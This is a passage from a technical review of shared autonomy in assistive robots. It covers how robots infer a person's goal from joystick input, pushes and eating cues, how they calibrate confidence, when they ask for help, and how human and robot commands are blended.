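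The environments were favourable, as the paper acknowledges. Every outcome was something the person might want, so there were no useless switches, and the person knew which action was most likely to lead to each outcome, so no interface was scrambled. Adding either problem can reduce the agreement between the rankings to zero. The agreement also weakened as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, and a household robot has far more of both. The simulation set ζ to 1, where a responsive robot with any sensor better than chance beats a fixed one. It does not show how well the rankings would agree at ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend.

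## Reading what a person wants from what they do

A real robot has to work out what a person wants from cues, which no robot had to do in those random environments. The person's actions must change the robot's estimate of the goal, and the new estimate must change what the arm does next. Most methods do this with the same piece of probability theory. They differ mainly in which cues they use and what they assume about how people produce them.

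### From one cue to a new plan

To learn from a cue, the robot needs to know how likely that cue would be under each possible goal. Designers often model the person as noisily rational, meaning that the person usually does what serves their goal and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For a goal g, the model gives an action a the probability

P(a | g) = exp(β Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′, g))

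Q(a, g) is the value of the action for that goal, including whatever the action makes possible later. The sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β (beta) determines how closely the person's choices follow value. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely whatever the goal, so a cue carries no information about the goal. When β is large, the person takes the best action almost every time. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a version without a separate β and traces it to maximum-entropy methods and to models of human behaviour in cognitive science.

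Suppose that pushing the joystick towards the wanted cup has a value of 1 and pushing the other way has a value of 0. The probability of a correct push is then exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), which is 0.8 when β is about 1.39. So far the 80% has described an imperfect sensor, but a robot that receives only the reading can treat a slip of the hand and a sensor error in the same way. If it starts from an even prior and the sensor reads "right", the update goes as follows:

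1. Multiply each prior by the likelihood of the reading. Cup B gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and cup A gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
2. Normalise by dividing both numbers by their sum, 0.5. The posterior is 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A.
3. Replan by choosing the action with the highest value, averaged over the goals with these probabilities as weights. The arm heads for B.

The robot then uses the posterior as its prior for the next reading. A second "right" raises the probability of B to 0.94, while a "left" brings it back to 0.5. The result also depends on β. With β set to 3, a single "right" would raise the probability of B to 0.95, which is too much for a reading that is wrong one time in five. A strong prior can also outweigh the cue, as it did when 95% of users wanted A. A goal that is missing from the robot's list never gains probability.

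Losey and colleagues point out that the averaging in the last step amounts to assuming that all uncertainty about the goal will vanish after the robot's next action. The robot therefore acts on what it already knows and never acts to find out more. For example, an arm that was unsure which of two cups the person wanted would not ask.

### What different cues reveal and cost

| Cue | What it reveals | What it costs the person |
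|---|---|---|
| Command | The outcome itself, if the robot can represent it | Attention, and often an interruption |
| Joystick or head movement | A direction for the next moment, and the goal only if the goals lie in different directions | Continuous effort |
| Push on the arm | A fault in the present motion and roughly how to fix it | Strength and reach |
| Correction during a task | That the robot's plan leads to the wrong result | Constant watching |
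| Chewing, talking or facial expression | Readiness or comfort, but seldom which outcome the person wants | Little deliberate effort, but the person has to put up with sensors |

Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson (2025), in *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving*, make their main distinction between active control, where a person's intentional movement directly triggers the robot's movement, and passive control, where the robot acts on signals people give unintentionally. Active control gives the person the most say over the robot but also takes the most effort. Their head-worn interface converts the angle of the wearer's head into motor speeds. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, used it at home for seven days.

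The same study also tried a mixture of cues. Words identified an object, software lined the gripper up with it, and Evans kept control of the remaining joints. This cut the time he needed to fetch a can by 70%, and his ratings of mental demand and effort each fell by four points on a seven-point scale. These results come from one man, but they fit what we would expect from the table, because a name identifies the can immediately while steering reveals it only gradually.

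### A push as a disturbance or as evidence

Suppose the arm is heading for cup A and the person shoves it towards B. Most robots that people can touch use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring attached to its planned path. In the version that Losey and colleagues use, the motor command is

u = K(q_r − q) + D(q̇_r − q̇)

where q is the position of the joints, q_r is the planned position, and K and D set the stiffness and the damping. The arm yields while the person pushes and swings back to its path when they let go, so the person can keep it away from A only by holding on. In Bayesian terms, such a robot treats every push as equally likely under every goal. The likelihoods cancel when it normalises, and the posterior equals the prior.

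The alternative starts from the premise that people push a robot because it is doing something wrong. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan presented the method in 2017, and the 2021 article extends it. The robot scores a path by adding up features, such as the path's length, the cup's height above the table and the cup's tilt, each multiplied by a weight. The person knows the right weights, and the robot has to learn them. When someone pushes, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, takes the bent path as the one the person would prefer, and updates its weights:

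new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The constant α sets the size of the step. If the bent path runs closer to the table, the weight on closeness rises and the robot replans the whole path with the new weight, so it also stays low over a second table, where nobody has pushed it.

Ten people tried this on a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup badly, tilting it, holding it too high or moving it over a laptop. Compared with plain impedance control, people used less force and spent less time in contact with the learning robot, and it followed the desired path more closely. Ratings of how well it understood what people wanted rose from 1.7 to 5.1 out of 7. All ten had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters chose the desired path and showed it to them, so the study tested whether people could convey a preference they had been given.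 Most of these preferences also concerned the robot's movements more than the outcome, although keeping the cup upright also prevents coffee from spilling.

People push imprecisely, and someone who pulls the arm down may tilt the cup by accident. One remedy is for the robot to update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. A study with twelve people compared this rule with the original one. When both the height and the tilt were wrong, the robot's final weights were more accurate under the new rule. When only the height was wrong, the new rule protected the tilt weight, but the robot learned the height weight less accurately. The new rule did not significantly change how long or how hard people pushed.

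### How far to trust corrections, and silence

Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that people can tell when the robot is about to make a mistake, that they step in only then, and that they weigh precision against physical effort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

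The script made the robot either competent, with plans that would succeed in 75% of trials, or incompetent, with plans that would succeed in 25%. It also varied the robot's motion. Predictable motion took an efficient path, legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an onlooker could tell early where the arm was going, and illegible motion started towards a different hole from the one the robot was going to use. Ten people took part in each of the six combinations of competence and motion.

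Wang and colleagues found that when the robot's motion was predictable or legible, people corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, with 14% to 16% of the path left rather than 4% to 5%. People missed 2.8% of the necessary corrections with the competent robot and 11.3% with the incompetent one. They also interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's sound plans, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers had predicted the opposite on all three measures. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

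The published rates are inconsistent, though. The incompetent robot planned to fail in 48 of its 64 trials. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they left about five failures and about sixteen successes uncorrected, so failures should make up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials. The paper reports 4.1%. Swapping the labels "competent" and "incompetent" makes the numbers roughly consistent, but it also reverses the finding on missed and unnecessary corrections. If the same swap affected the timing data, the timing finding would be reversed too. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is unsafe to say which robot people correct more readily.

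The figures show that the meaning of silence depends on who is watching which robot, whichever way the labels go. Suppose the cup-fetching arm sets off towards A from an even prior and the user does nothing. That silence would raise the probability of A to 0.97 if users behaved like the group that missed 2.8% of failures and interrupted 9.8% of sound plans, and to 0.90 if they behaved like the other group. Both groups had agreed to watch a robot for a whole session and expected extra pay for its successes. Someone chatting over dinner would probably let many more mistakes pass, and a robot that took their silence for approval would misjudge what they wanted.

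Legible motion did not significantly improve people's ability to tell when a correction was necessary, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of ten. More forceful corrections tended to be more precise, but the link was weak. It was weaker when an incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably. How much force someone uses is therefore a poor guide to how precisely they have shown what they want.

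### Feeding robots that respond to unintended cues

A person who eats with a robot's help has to tell it when to bring each bite, and using a button or gesture for every mouthful soon gets in the way of the meal. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a contact microphone at the throat to pick up head movement, chewing and speech. Twice a second, a small neural network uses the last second of data to predict the time until the next bite. If that time is above a threshold, the arm stops; otherwise, it moves towards the mouth. The user can adjust the threshold to make the arm approach sooner or later.

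The predictions are rough, off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for a model that always guesses the mean. The arm can still use them because a later prediction can reverse a wrong stop or start.

Fifteen people without motor impairments ate with this system and two alternatives, with straps limiting their movement to imitate a severe impairment. With one alternative, they opened their mouths at a camera to call for each bite. With the other, the robot brought food every 45 seconds. Thirteen people ranked the wearable sensors first overall, thirteen ranked them first for eating alone, and ten ranked them first for eating while talking to someone.

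Participants felt significantly more in control with the wearables than with the timer, but the wearables and the mouth signal did not differ significantly. So the preference for unintended cues probably had more to do with effort and interruptions than with feeling more in control. Two people with motor impairments tried the wearables, but not the alternatives, at home with a different robot. One chose the least assertive setting and the other the most assertive, and both liked the result.

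*Control Without Control* analyses participants' comments from this study and comments on CRAFTT, a feeding system developed independently at Imperial College London. CRAFTT uses a camera to track facial expressions, head movements and gaze, and compares them with the person's own baseline to detect signs of discomfort. It then adjusts how fast the food approaches and how far from the mouth it stops. Twenty-six people without impairments tried CRAFTT and a version that did not adapt, without knowing which was which. Both systems use what *Control Without Control* calls implicit control, in which the robot acts on its own but adjusts to the person's natural behaviour instead of commands.

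Participants linked felt control to a responsive robot in 11 of the 15 relevant responses about WAFFLE and 13 of the 15 about CRAFTT. These counts include only responses that touched on the subject, not all participants. A single annotator did the initial coding for each study, so the fractions are less certain than they look. The paper reports that most participants across the two studies preferred implicit control. In the WAFFLE rankings, 13 of 15 did, but the paper gives no count for CRAFTT.

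People also wanted different things from the adaptation. One CRAFTT participant liked the adaptive robot because it was faster, and another because it was slower. The system ended up behaving differently for different people.

According to the paper, a few WAFFLE participants still preferred to signal explicitly by opening their mouths because it gave them direct control. One valued the "explicit cue", and another complained that making the wearable-driven robot wait meant "coming up with something". Yet when asked in the original study why they had ranked their favourite method first, both gave reasons that favoured the wearables. They may have felt more in control with the mouth signal and still preferred to eat with the wearables. In the CRAFTT study, some participants chose the robot that did not adapt because it was consistent.

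### When a responsive robot still gives no control

A robot must respond to a person to give them control over anything that only the robot can bring about, as the fixed robot showed. The feeding timer gave the eater no control over when the food came, even though one participant preferred it to both of the other methods. Knowing when the spoon would come made it easier to plan what to say, which is control over the conversation rather than the feeding.

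A robot can respond to every cue and still leave the person without control if the cues don't show what the person wants. A feeding robot can infer from chewing when someone wants a bite, but not which food they want. In the WAFFLE study, a small display showed which bowl the robot would scoop from next, but people could not use the wearables to ask for another. Cues can also mislead the robot about timing. One participant was happy to talk with a full mouth and wanted food while speaking, but the system treated speech as a signal to stop.

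The robot must also map the cue to the right outcome, which the swapped robot fails to do. The feeding study had a milder version of this problem. When people opened their mouths as the spoon approached, the movement made the arm stop just short of them. For the home study, Padmanabha and colleagues had the arm complete the last five centimetres regardless. The less responsive arm was better at delivering bites that people wanted, but the wearables could no longer stop it if someone changed their mind at the last moment.

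A person must be able to predict the mapping when their cues are deliberate, as the swapped joystick showed. The requirement is weaker for unintended cues. Several CRAFTT participants preferred the adaptive robot without being able to say why, and chewing will hold back a WAFFLE arm whether or not the person knows it. People do need to know the mapping when the robot misreads a cue, or when they want a result that their ordinary behaviour does not express, such as a pause when they are neither chewing nor talking. Knowing it can also be a burden. Some participants felt that they had to stay "unnaturally still" for the feeding robot.

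A responsive manner can also increase people's trust without improving their results. In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a talking robot. One version offered encouragement and help when it inferred that the person was frustrated, and the other gave only basic guidance and direct answers. People trusted the responsive version more, as long as communication worked reasonably well, but there was no reliable difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. The study was small, and dropouts disturbed the random assignment, so these findings are only suggestive.

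### Adaptation and predictability

One objection is that a robot that keeps adapting becomes harder to predict, and people cannot control a robot they cannot predict. In the experiment with pushes, participants rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response at 4.7 out of 7 for the learning robot and 4.9 for the one that always returned to its path. The difference was not significant, but ten people are too few to show that the two are equally predictable. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes made the learning robot seem to "fall into another mode".

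The responsive robot from the first section can change its choice with every reading, but it always follows the same rule, so apart from sensor errors a user knows what each push will do. A robot that accumulates evidence can respond differently to the same push, as the cups show. From an even prior, one reading of "right" sends it to B. After two readings of "left", the same "right" only lowers the probability of A from 0.94 to 0.8, and the arm keeps going to A. A user who has lost count of the earlier readings will find that the joystick works only some of the time.

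The objection is therefore correct about robots with a memory, but the memory also makes the outcome more reliable. If the user pushes three times for the same cup and the robot follows the majority of its readings, the user gets that cup about 90% of the time instead of 80%. Since controllability concerns outcomes, this gain can be worth a less predictable response to each push. The trade is bad for a user who changes their mind, because the robot will treat the new wish as noise until enough readings support it.

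Designers can reduce the drawbacks of inferring what a person wants from what they do. *Control Without Control* recommends implicit control only where people can easily understand how their behaviour affects the robot, and it allows for an explicit safety override as well. A robot that learns from pushes can also let people feel its current plan. After each correction, Losey and colleagues replan the path from its original starting point instead of from wherever the person has moved the arm. Replanning from the arm's current position would save computing time, but the arm would then offer no resistance, and the person could not feel where it was heading or whether it needed another push.

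## Keeping the robot from being too sure of its guess

A robot that remembers earlier cues can become so sure of a person's goal that the next few cues do not change what it does. In the cup example, each reading of "right" divides the odds on A by four, because someone who wants B produces that reading four times as often as someone who wants A. An arm that fetches the more probable cup switches to B once the odds on A fall below 1. How long that takes someone who wants B depends on the prior:

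| Prior for A | Odds on A | "Right" readings in a row before the arm switches | Average number of readings if one in five is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 5 | 8.3 |

The last column is higher because each wrong reading cancels a correct one. Before the switch, the pushes lower the robot's probability for A, but the arm still heads for A. If it arrives before the switch, the pushes don't change the outcome. A patient user can overcome any prior short of certainty, and the number of readings needed grows slowly as the prior gets stronger, because each one offsets another factor of four in the odds. If the prior is exactly 1, though, pushes can't lower it, and the arm behaves like the fixed robot.

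After two pushes, an arm with a prior of 0.95 is one reading away from switching, but its user cannot tell it from the fixed robot and may well give up. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem in assistive arms. Users cannot see the robot's guess, so they notice a wrong one only when the arm has strayed far from where they wanted it, and they then have to correct it a great deal. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) kept the controller the same and varied only how the robot showed or spoke its guess. Feedback significantly improved the match between the user's intent and the robot's guess, and people needed fewer corrections. Some of the lost control therefore comes from people not knowing what the robot has inferred.

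### Three sources of overconfidence

A robot may start with a prior that is stronger than the evidence for it. Suppose a designer surveys one office, finds that 95% of people want A, and installs the arm with that prior in another office, where only 60% do. The arm should switch to B after one reading, but it waits for three. The sign of this problem is that people who want B often get A, while the reverse almost never happens, and people can eventually get B if they push consistently enough. The designer can't find the problem in a log of deliveries, because when the arm nearly always delivers A, nearly everyone seems to want A.

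A robot can also misjudge how reliable people's actions are, which in the noisily rational model means using the wrong β. Suppose a designer sets β too high, at 3, and the arm starts from an even prior and commits to a cup once that cup's probability reaches 95%. The arm then commits after one reading and brings the wrong cup one time in five. With the correct β, it would wait until one direction led by three readings. This would take about five readings on average, and the arm would bring the wrong cup less than 2% of the time. When β is wrong in this way, the robot's probabilities don't match its success rate, and it makes mistakes in both directions.

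Setting β too low instead makes the robot overconfident in its prior. If it treats readings as only 60% accurate, each reading that favors B divides the odds against B by 1.5, so someone who wants B needs eight such readings in a row to overcome a prior of 0.95 against it.

Counting the same evidence several times has the same effect as setting β too high. If the robot samples the joystick ten times a second and treats the samples as independent, a one-second slip of the hand shifts the odds by a factor of more than a million. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) warns of a similar error between the parts of a robot. If the robot links a phrase to the wrong object, that mistake can affect its description of the task, its choice of skill and its record of the scene, so the three may agree only because they share the mistake.

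The third source of overconfidence is a list of goals that omits the person's actual goal. Suppose the person reaches for a cup C that is not on the robot's list, with a movement that someone who wanted A would make once in 1,000 attempts and someone who wanted B once in 50,000. Neither goal explains the movement well, but it is fifty times more likely under A than under B, so a robot that considers only those two goals and starts with them equally likely gives A a probability of 0.98. The symptom is that the person keeps fighting the robot in a way that fits none of its goals, and more evidence does not help.

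*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The experimenters placed the target between two nearby objects that were on the robot's fixed list. The robot always gave high confidence to one of the listed objects, and people did significantly better with no assistance. One participant thought the task was impossible because the robot kept switching between the two listed objects: "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" The paper's system, VOSA, depends less on a fixed list because it uses a camera to find candidate objects as it goes.

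Listing every goal is impractical because, as *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out, a complete list would include possible but unlikely tasks such as throwing the mustard. Designers therefore restrict the robot to goals that are plausible in the current scene, and it can infer the person's goal only if that goal is among them.

### Situational confidence

Ordinary Bayesian updating finds the goal on the list that fits best, without checking whether it fits well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot estimate β, which designers usually fix in advance, from how well each goal explains what the person does. If some goal makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, β is high for that goal. If the behaviour looks like noise under every goal,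 β is low for all of them, which suggests that the right goal is missing. The paper calls this running estimate situational confidence.

With the cups, the estimate of β is the natural logarithm of the ratio of readings that fit the best cup to readings that do not. Eight readings of "left" and two of "right" give ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the value for an ordinary user who wants A. Suppose someone wants cup C, which has no direction on the joystick, and produces six readings of "left" and four of "right". The usual update, with β at 1.39, still gives A a probability of 0.94. The estimated β is only ln 1.5, or about 0.41, because A fits those readings poorly.

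For pushes on an arm, Bobu and colleagues compare the push that the person gave with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Their estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on physical effort. Someone who presses the arm straight down to lower a cup uses nearly the least force possible, so β̂ is high. If the robot knows about height but not tilt, and someone twists the cup upright, most of the effort does nothing for height and β̂ is low. The robot then scales the change to its weights by the probability that something it knows about explains the push. If that probability is zero, it learns nothing.

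In one study, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right feature with high confidence. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which none of the features covered, confidence was low and the probabilities were spread almost evenly.

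From a different starting position, though, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. The method could also fail to recognise a feature it knew. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore left the robot unsure, but all twelve demonstrations together pointed to the right feature.

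Another twelve people corrected the arm as it moved, and the robot learned from their corrections. In two of the four tasks, the robot's model lacked the feature they were correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β, but there was no significant difference when the feature was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, including less need to undo their own corrections. They did not rate it significantly better at understanding them or at doing the task as they wanted. We should expect this, since the method stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson but cannot supply the missing feature.

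Bobu and colleagues regard it as a fundamental limitation that a robot can mistake a wrong set of goals for mild noise. In the cup example, suppose the arm decides that it has no good explanation unless at least seven of ten readings point to the same cup. It will wrongly reject about 12% of ordinary users who want A. If people who want C push left and right at random, it will still accept about 34% of them as wanting A or B. With forty readings and a cut-off of twenty-six, these error rates fall to about 1% and 8%.

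More evidence helps only if it includes situations where people with different goals would act differently. If C stands directly behind A, everyone who wants C pushes left, and the robot cannot distinguish them from people who want A, however many readings it takes. Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as robots consider richer sets of goals, because some wrong goal is then more likely to fit the evidence. The method also cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people make mistakes.

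### What a robot can do when nothing fits

A robot's low situational confidence can give the person more control or less, depending on how the robot responds. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone might dismiss corrections it cannot explain and carry on with its task. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it leaves the person with no influence if their goal isn't among those the robot considers. For collaborative tasks, they suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification.

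In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot hands control back to the person as β̂, its confidence in its guess, falls. To estimate β̂, the robot compares the cost of the path so far, plus the best way to finish it, with the cost of the best path from the start. The greater the extra cost per step, the lower β̂ is. The person's share of control is the smaller of 1 and 1/β̂, so they have full control when β̂ is 1 or less and a quarter of it when β̂ is 4.

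Zurek and colleagues tested this by guiding a simulated arm along the best path to a goal that was missing from its list of possible goals. The probability of one wrong goal quickly rose to 1. A rule based on this probability would have cut the user's share of control to zero, but β̂ stayed so low that the user would have kept full control.

Eleven people then controlled the simulated arm with a keyboard. With a known goal, the method reduced effort and error compared with no assistance. With an unknown goal or an unknown skill (pouring from a cup), it required significantly less effort and produced smaller errors than an established blending method that based its assistance on the distance to the predicted goal. It performed about as well as no assistance in these cases because the robot mostly left control to the person. After five demonstrations from each person, the robot could also help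 with the new tasks, and people rated its help on these tasks well only in this condition.

Returning control to a person helps only if they can steer the robot. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who is pursuing a known goal but gives very noisy input may seem to have a new goal. Someone who needs assistance because of a severe tremor could therefore lose that assistance because of the tremor. The study does not show how often this would happen, because its participants came from a campus and most had technical backgrounds.

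Researchers first used β in this way to predict where people would walk. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) considered a small drone flying through a room with a person in it. The drone predicts a narrow path to the person's goal when β is high, but allows for movement in many directions and plans a wider detour when β is low. It updates probabilities for about ten values of β and gives older observations less weight, so its confidence can fall quickly when the person changes course.

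Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by sixteen people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with one that was always confident and one that was always doubtful. All three performed similarly when people walked straight to a known goal. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drones did not know about, the adaptive drone kept farther from them than the other two and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the drone, so the experiment tested prediction and safety, not whether anyone could influence what the drone did.

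Some recent systems still tie assistance to the probability of a goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) presents BRACE, which gave the robot a weight of about 0.28 when the person's intent was ambiguous and about 0.74 once its confidence in the goal rose. The paper credits this behaviour with preserving users' agency. That is plausible when the person's goal is on the robot's list of possible goals. But the experiment by Zurek and colleagues suggests that if the goal is missing, the probability of a listed goal may still rise and increase the robot's weight.

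A single confidence score can also hide what the robot is unsure about. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* recommends matching the response to the kind of uncertainty. The robot should ask when it does not know which object a person means, and look when it does not know whether its last action worked. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) adds that recognising a task does not mean the robot can carry it out reliably. For example, a robot arm may correctly identify that someone wants cup B but still knock it over.

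### Why calibration does not secure control

A robot is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people want each option. When it gives A a probability of 0.83, for example, people should want A 83% of the time. Better priors and better estimates of β improve calibration, but even a perfectly calibrated robot can ignore what someone asks for, as the arm does when it takes one reading and 95% of people want A.

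Taking more readings gives the minority only limited help. Suppose the arm takes three readings before choosing. With a prior of 0.95, it fetches B only if all three come back as "right", which happens for 51% (0.8³) of people who want B. Someone who wants A gets B only if all three readings are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time. An arm with an even prior follows the majority of the readings.

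| Prior for A | People who want A and get it | People who want B and get it | Wrong cups per 1,000 users, if 95% want A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 51% | 32 (8 who wanted A, 24 who wanted B) |
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% | 104 (99 who wanted A, 5 who wanted B) |

Switching to the even prior means 19 more people get the B they want, but nearly five times as many, 91, no longer get the A they want. If all wrong cups are equally bad, the calibrated robot is clearly better. But three quarters of its mistakes affect the 5% of people who want B. On Heitzig and Potham's individual-power score, with ζ set to 2, the calibrated robot gets 0.32 bits and the even-prior robot gets 0.68.

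The even-prior robot spreads control more evenly by being badly calibrated. After one reading of "right", it gives B a probability of 0.8, although only 17% of the people who produce that reading want B. Instead of building in a false belief, a designer can change the decision rule. *GUIDER* (2026) distinguishes estimating what a user is trying to do from deciding how the robot should intervene. If the robot keeps its accurate prior but counts a wrong cup as ten times worse for someone who wants B, it will make the same choices after three readings as the even-prior robot. That weight would be reasonable if A contained milk and most people who asked for B were allergic to it, but it would be harder to defend if the cups held tea and coffee.

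Who loses out also depends on what the 95% measures. If 95% of a population of strangers want A, the same minority loses out every time so that everyone else gets slightly better service. But if one person wants A on 95% of days, that person gets slightly better service on most days and loses out on the rest, and might well choose the arrangement.

A robot that keeps its readings from one day to the next can help someone who always wants B. With three readings a day and a starting prior of 0.95, that person gets B 51% of the time on the first day, 66% on the second and 91% on the third. But the saved readings work against someone who changes their mind after months of wanting A.

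Changes of mind also cause trouble within a single movement. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes an experiment in which a monkey steered a robot through a brain implant and the target sometimes jumped midway. The shared controller had to distinguish noise in the signal from a new intention. It succeeded in 67.4% of these trials, compared with 79.7% under the monkey's direct control. The result comes from one animal, but it shows that assistance can be worse than no assistance when the goal changes.

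### Asking the person

Changing the prior helps one group at the expense of another, but a question can help both because it brings in new evidence. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan. It works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
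2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The designers set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that does not assume the model's probabilities are accurate. They collect several hundred example situations in which they know the right answer, then choose a threshold low enough that the right answer passes it in the required share of cases, say 85%. If new situations resemble the examples and people answer correctly, the robot succeeds at least that often (with a small allowance for an unlucky set of examples). With a poor model, the robot asks for help more often rather than making more mistakes. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, a robot using the language model PaLM-2L asked for help 67% of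 the time, and one using GPT-3.5 asked 86% of the time.

Ren and colleagues also had a real robot arm sort toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

KnowNo's guarantee is an average over situations, so it does not protect people with unusual goals. Suppose the cup-fetching arm has the correct prior of 0.95 for A, takes one reading, and must succeed 90% of the time. When a user wants A, as 95% do, the arm gives A a probability of at least 0.83, so the threshold can be 0.83. B never passes that threshold, so the arm never asks, and it exceeds its target even though nobody who wants B gets B. Raising the target to 97% lowers the threshold to 0.17, and B then passes whenever the reading is "right". The arm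 asks 23% of the time, and people who want B get it 80% of the time if they answer accurately. A designer who cares about control could set a separate target for each goal, so that success with A cannot make up for failure with B.

The robot must also give the person's answer enough weight. KnowNo treats the answer as final, but a robot that treats it only as evidence can still override it. After a reading of "right", the arm's odds on A are 4.75 to 1, so it will accept the answer "B" only if it expects answers to be right more than 83% of the time. Confusing questions make that accuracy harder to reach. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, note that questions chosen only for how well they separate the candidates can be hard to answer, which leads to wrong or uncertain replies and further questions.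 Their system looks for visible attributes, such as colour or shape, that narrow down the candidates and are easy for people to judge.

### Too little confidence

Some doubt is useful, partly because it can give a robot a reason to accept being switched off, but a robot with too much doubt is a poor assistant. It may wait for evidence it doesn't need, ask questions whose answers it could have guessed, or act on slips of the hand, as the even-prior arm does more often than the calibrated one. In more complicated systems, the guess can also be unstable. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* notes that when models combining vision and language rank a user's possible intentions, the top choice often switches back and forth.

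A question is worth asking if the robot is likely enough to be wrong without it. With a prior of 0.95, fetching A is a mistake about 1% of the time after a reading of "left" and 17% of the time after "right". If an interruption is a tenth as bad as a wrong cup, the robot should ask only after "right".

An over-cautious robot can wear people out with questions. Ren and colleagues tested a baseline that kept adding options until their total probability reached the target. With a target of 75%, it asked for help at 87% of steps. *PACT* (2026) compared ways of deciding when to ask during repeated household assistance. It found that one method asked often without a proportional gain in accuracy, while methods trained to decide when a question was needed achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions.

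Language models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on placing pieces according to a person's instructions, some of which were ambiguous. When the models saw images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the study to show that their questions reliably came at the right moments. A designer therefore cannot assume that a robot built on a language model will ask when it should, and needs to test it with instructions known to be ambiguous.

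## Sharing the controls between person and robot

Asking the person a question works for a choice they can make once. But while an arm is moving, the person may be using the joystick continuously, and the robot needs an arbitration rule to combine each push with its own plan into a single motion. This rule determines whether the person has a veto, meaning they can use the ordinary controls to keep the arm from heading for an outcome they don't want.

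### Linear blending

The simplest rule takes a weighted average:

motion = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's plan

Here α is the robot's weight, between 0 and 1. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) credits the general form to Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), who showed that several older methods are special cases of it. For example, a robot that takes over completely once its confidence passes a threshold is a blend whose α jumps from 0 to 1. Blending is still popular. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and classed 32 as input blending. Only optimization had more, with 41.

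Suppose the person pushes the joystick fully right, which counts as +1, and the robot plans to go left at the same speed, −1. The motion is (1 − α) − α, or 1 − 2α, so the arm goes right only if α is below 0.5. At α = 0.7, it goes left at 0.4 of full speed. The limit on α depends on the two speeds, and rises to two thirds if the robot's plan never exceeds half the person's top speed.

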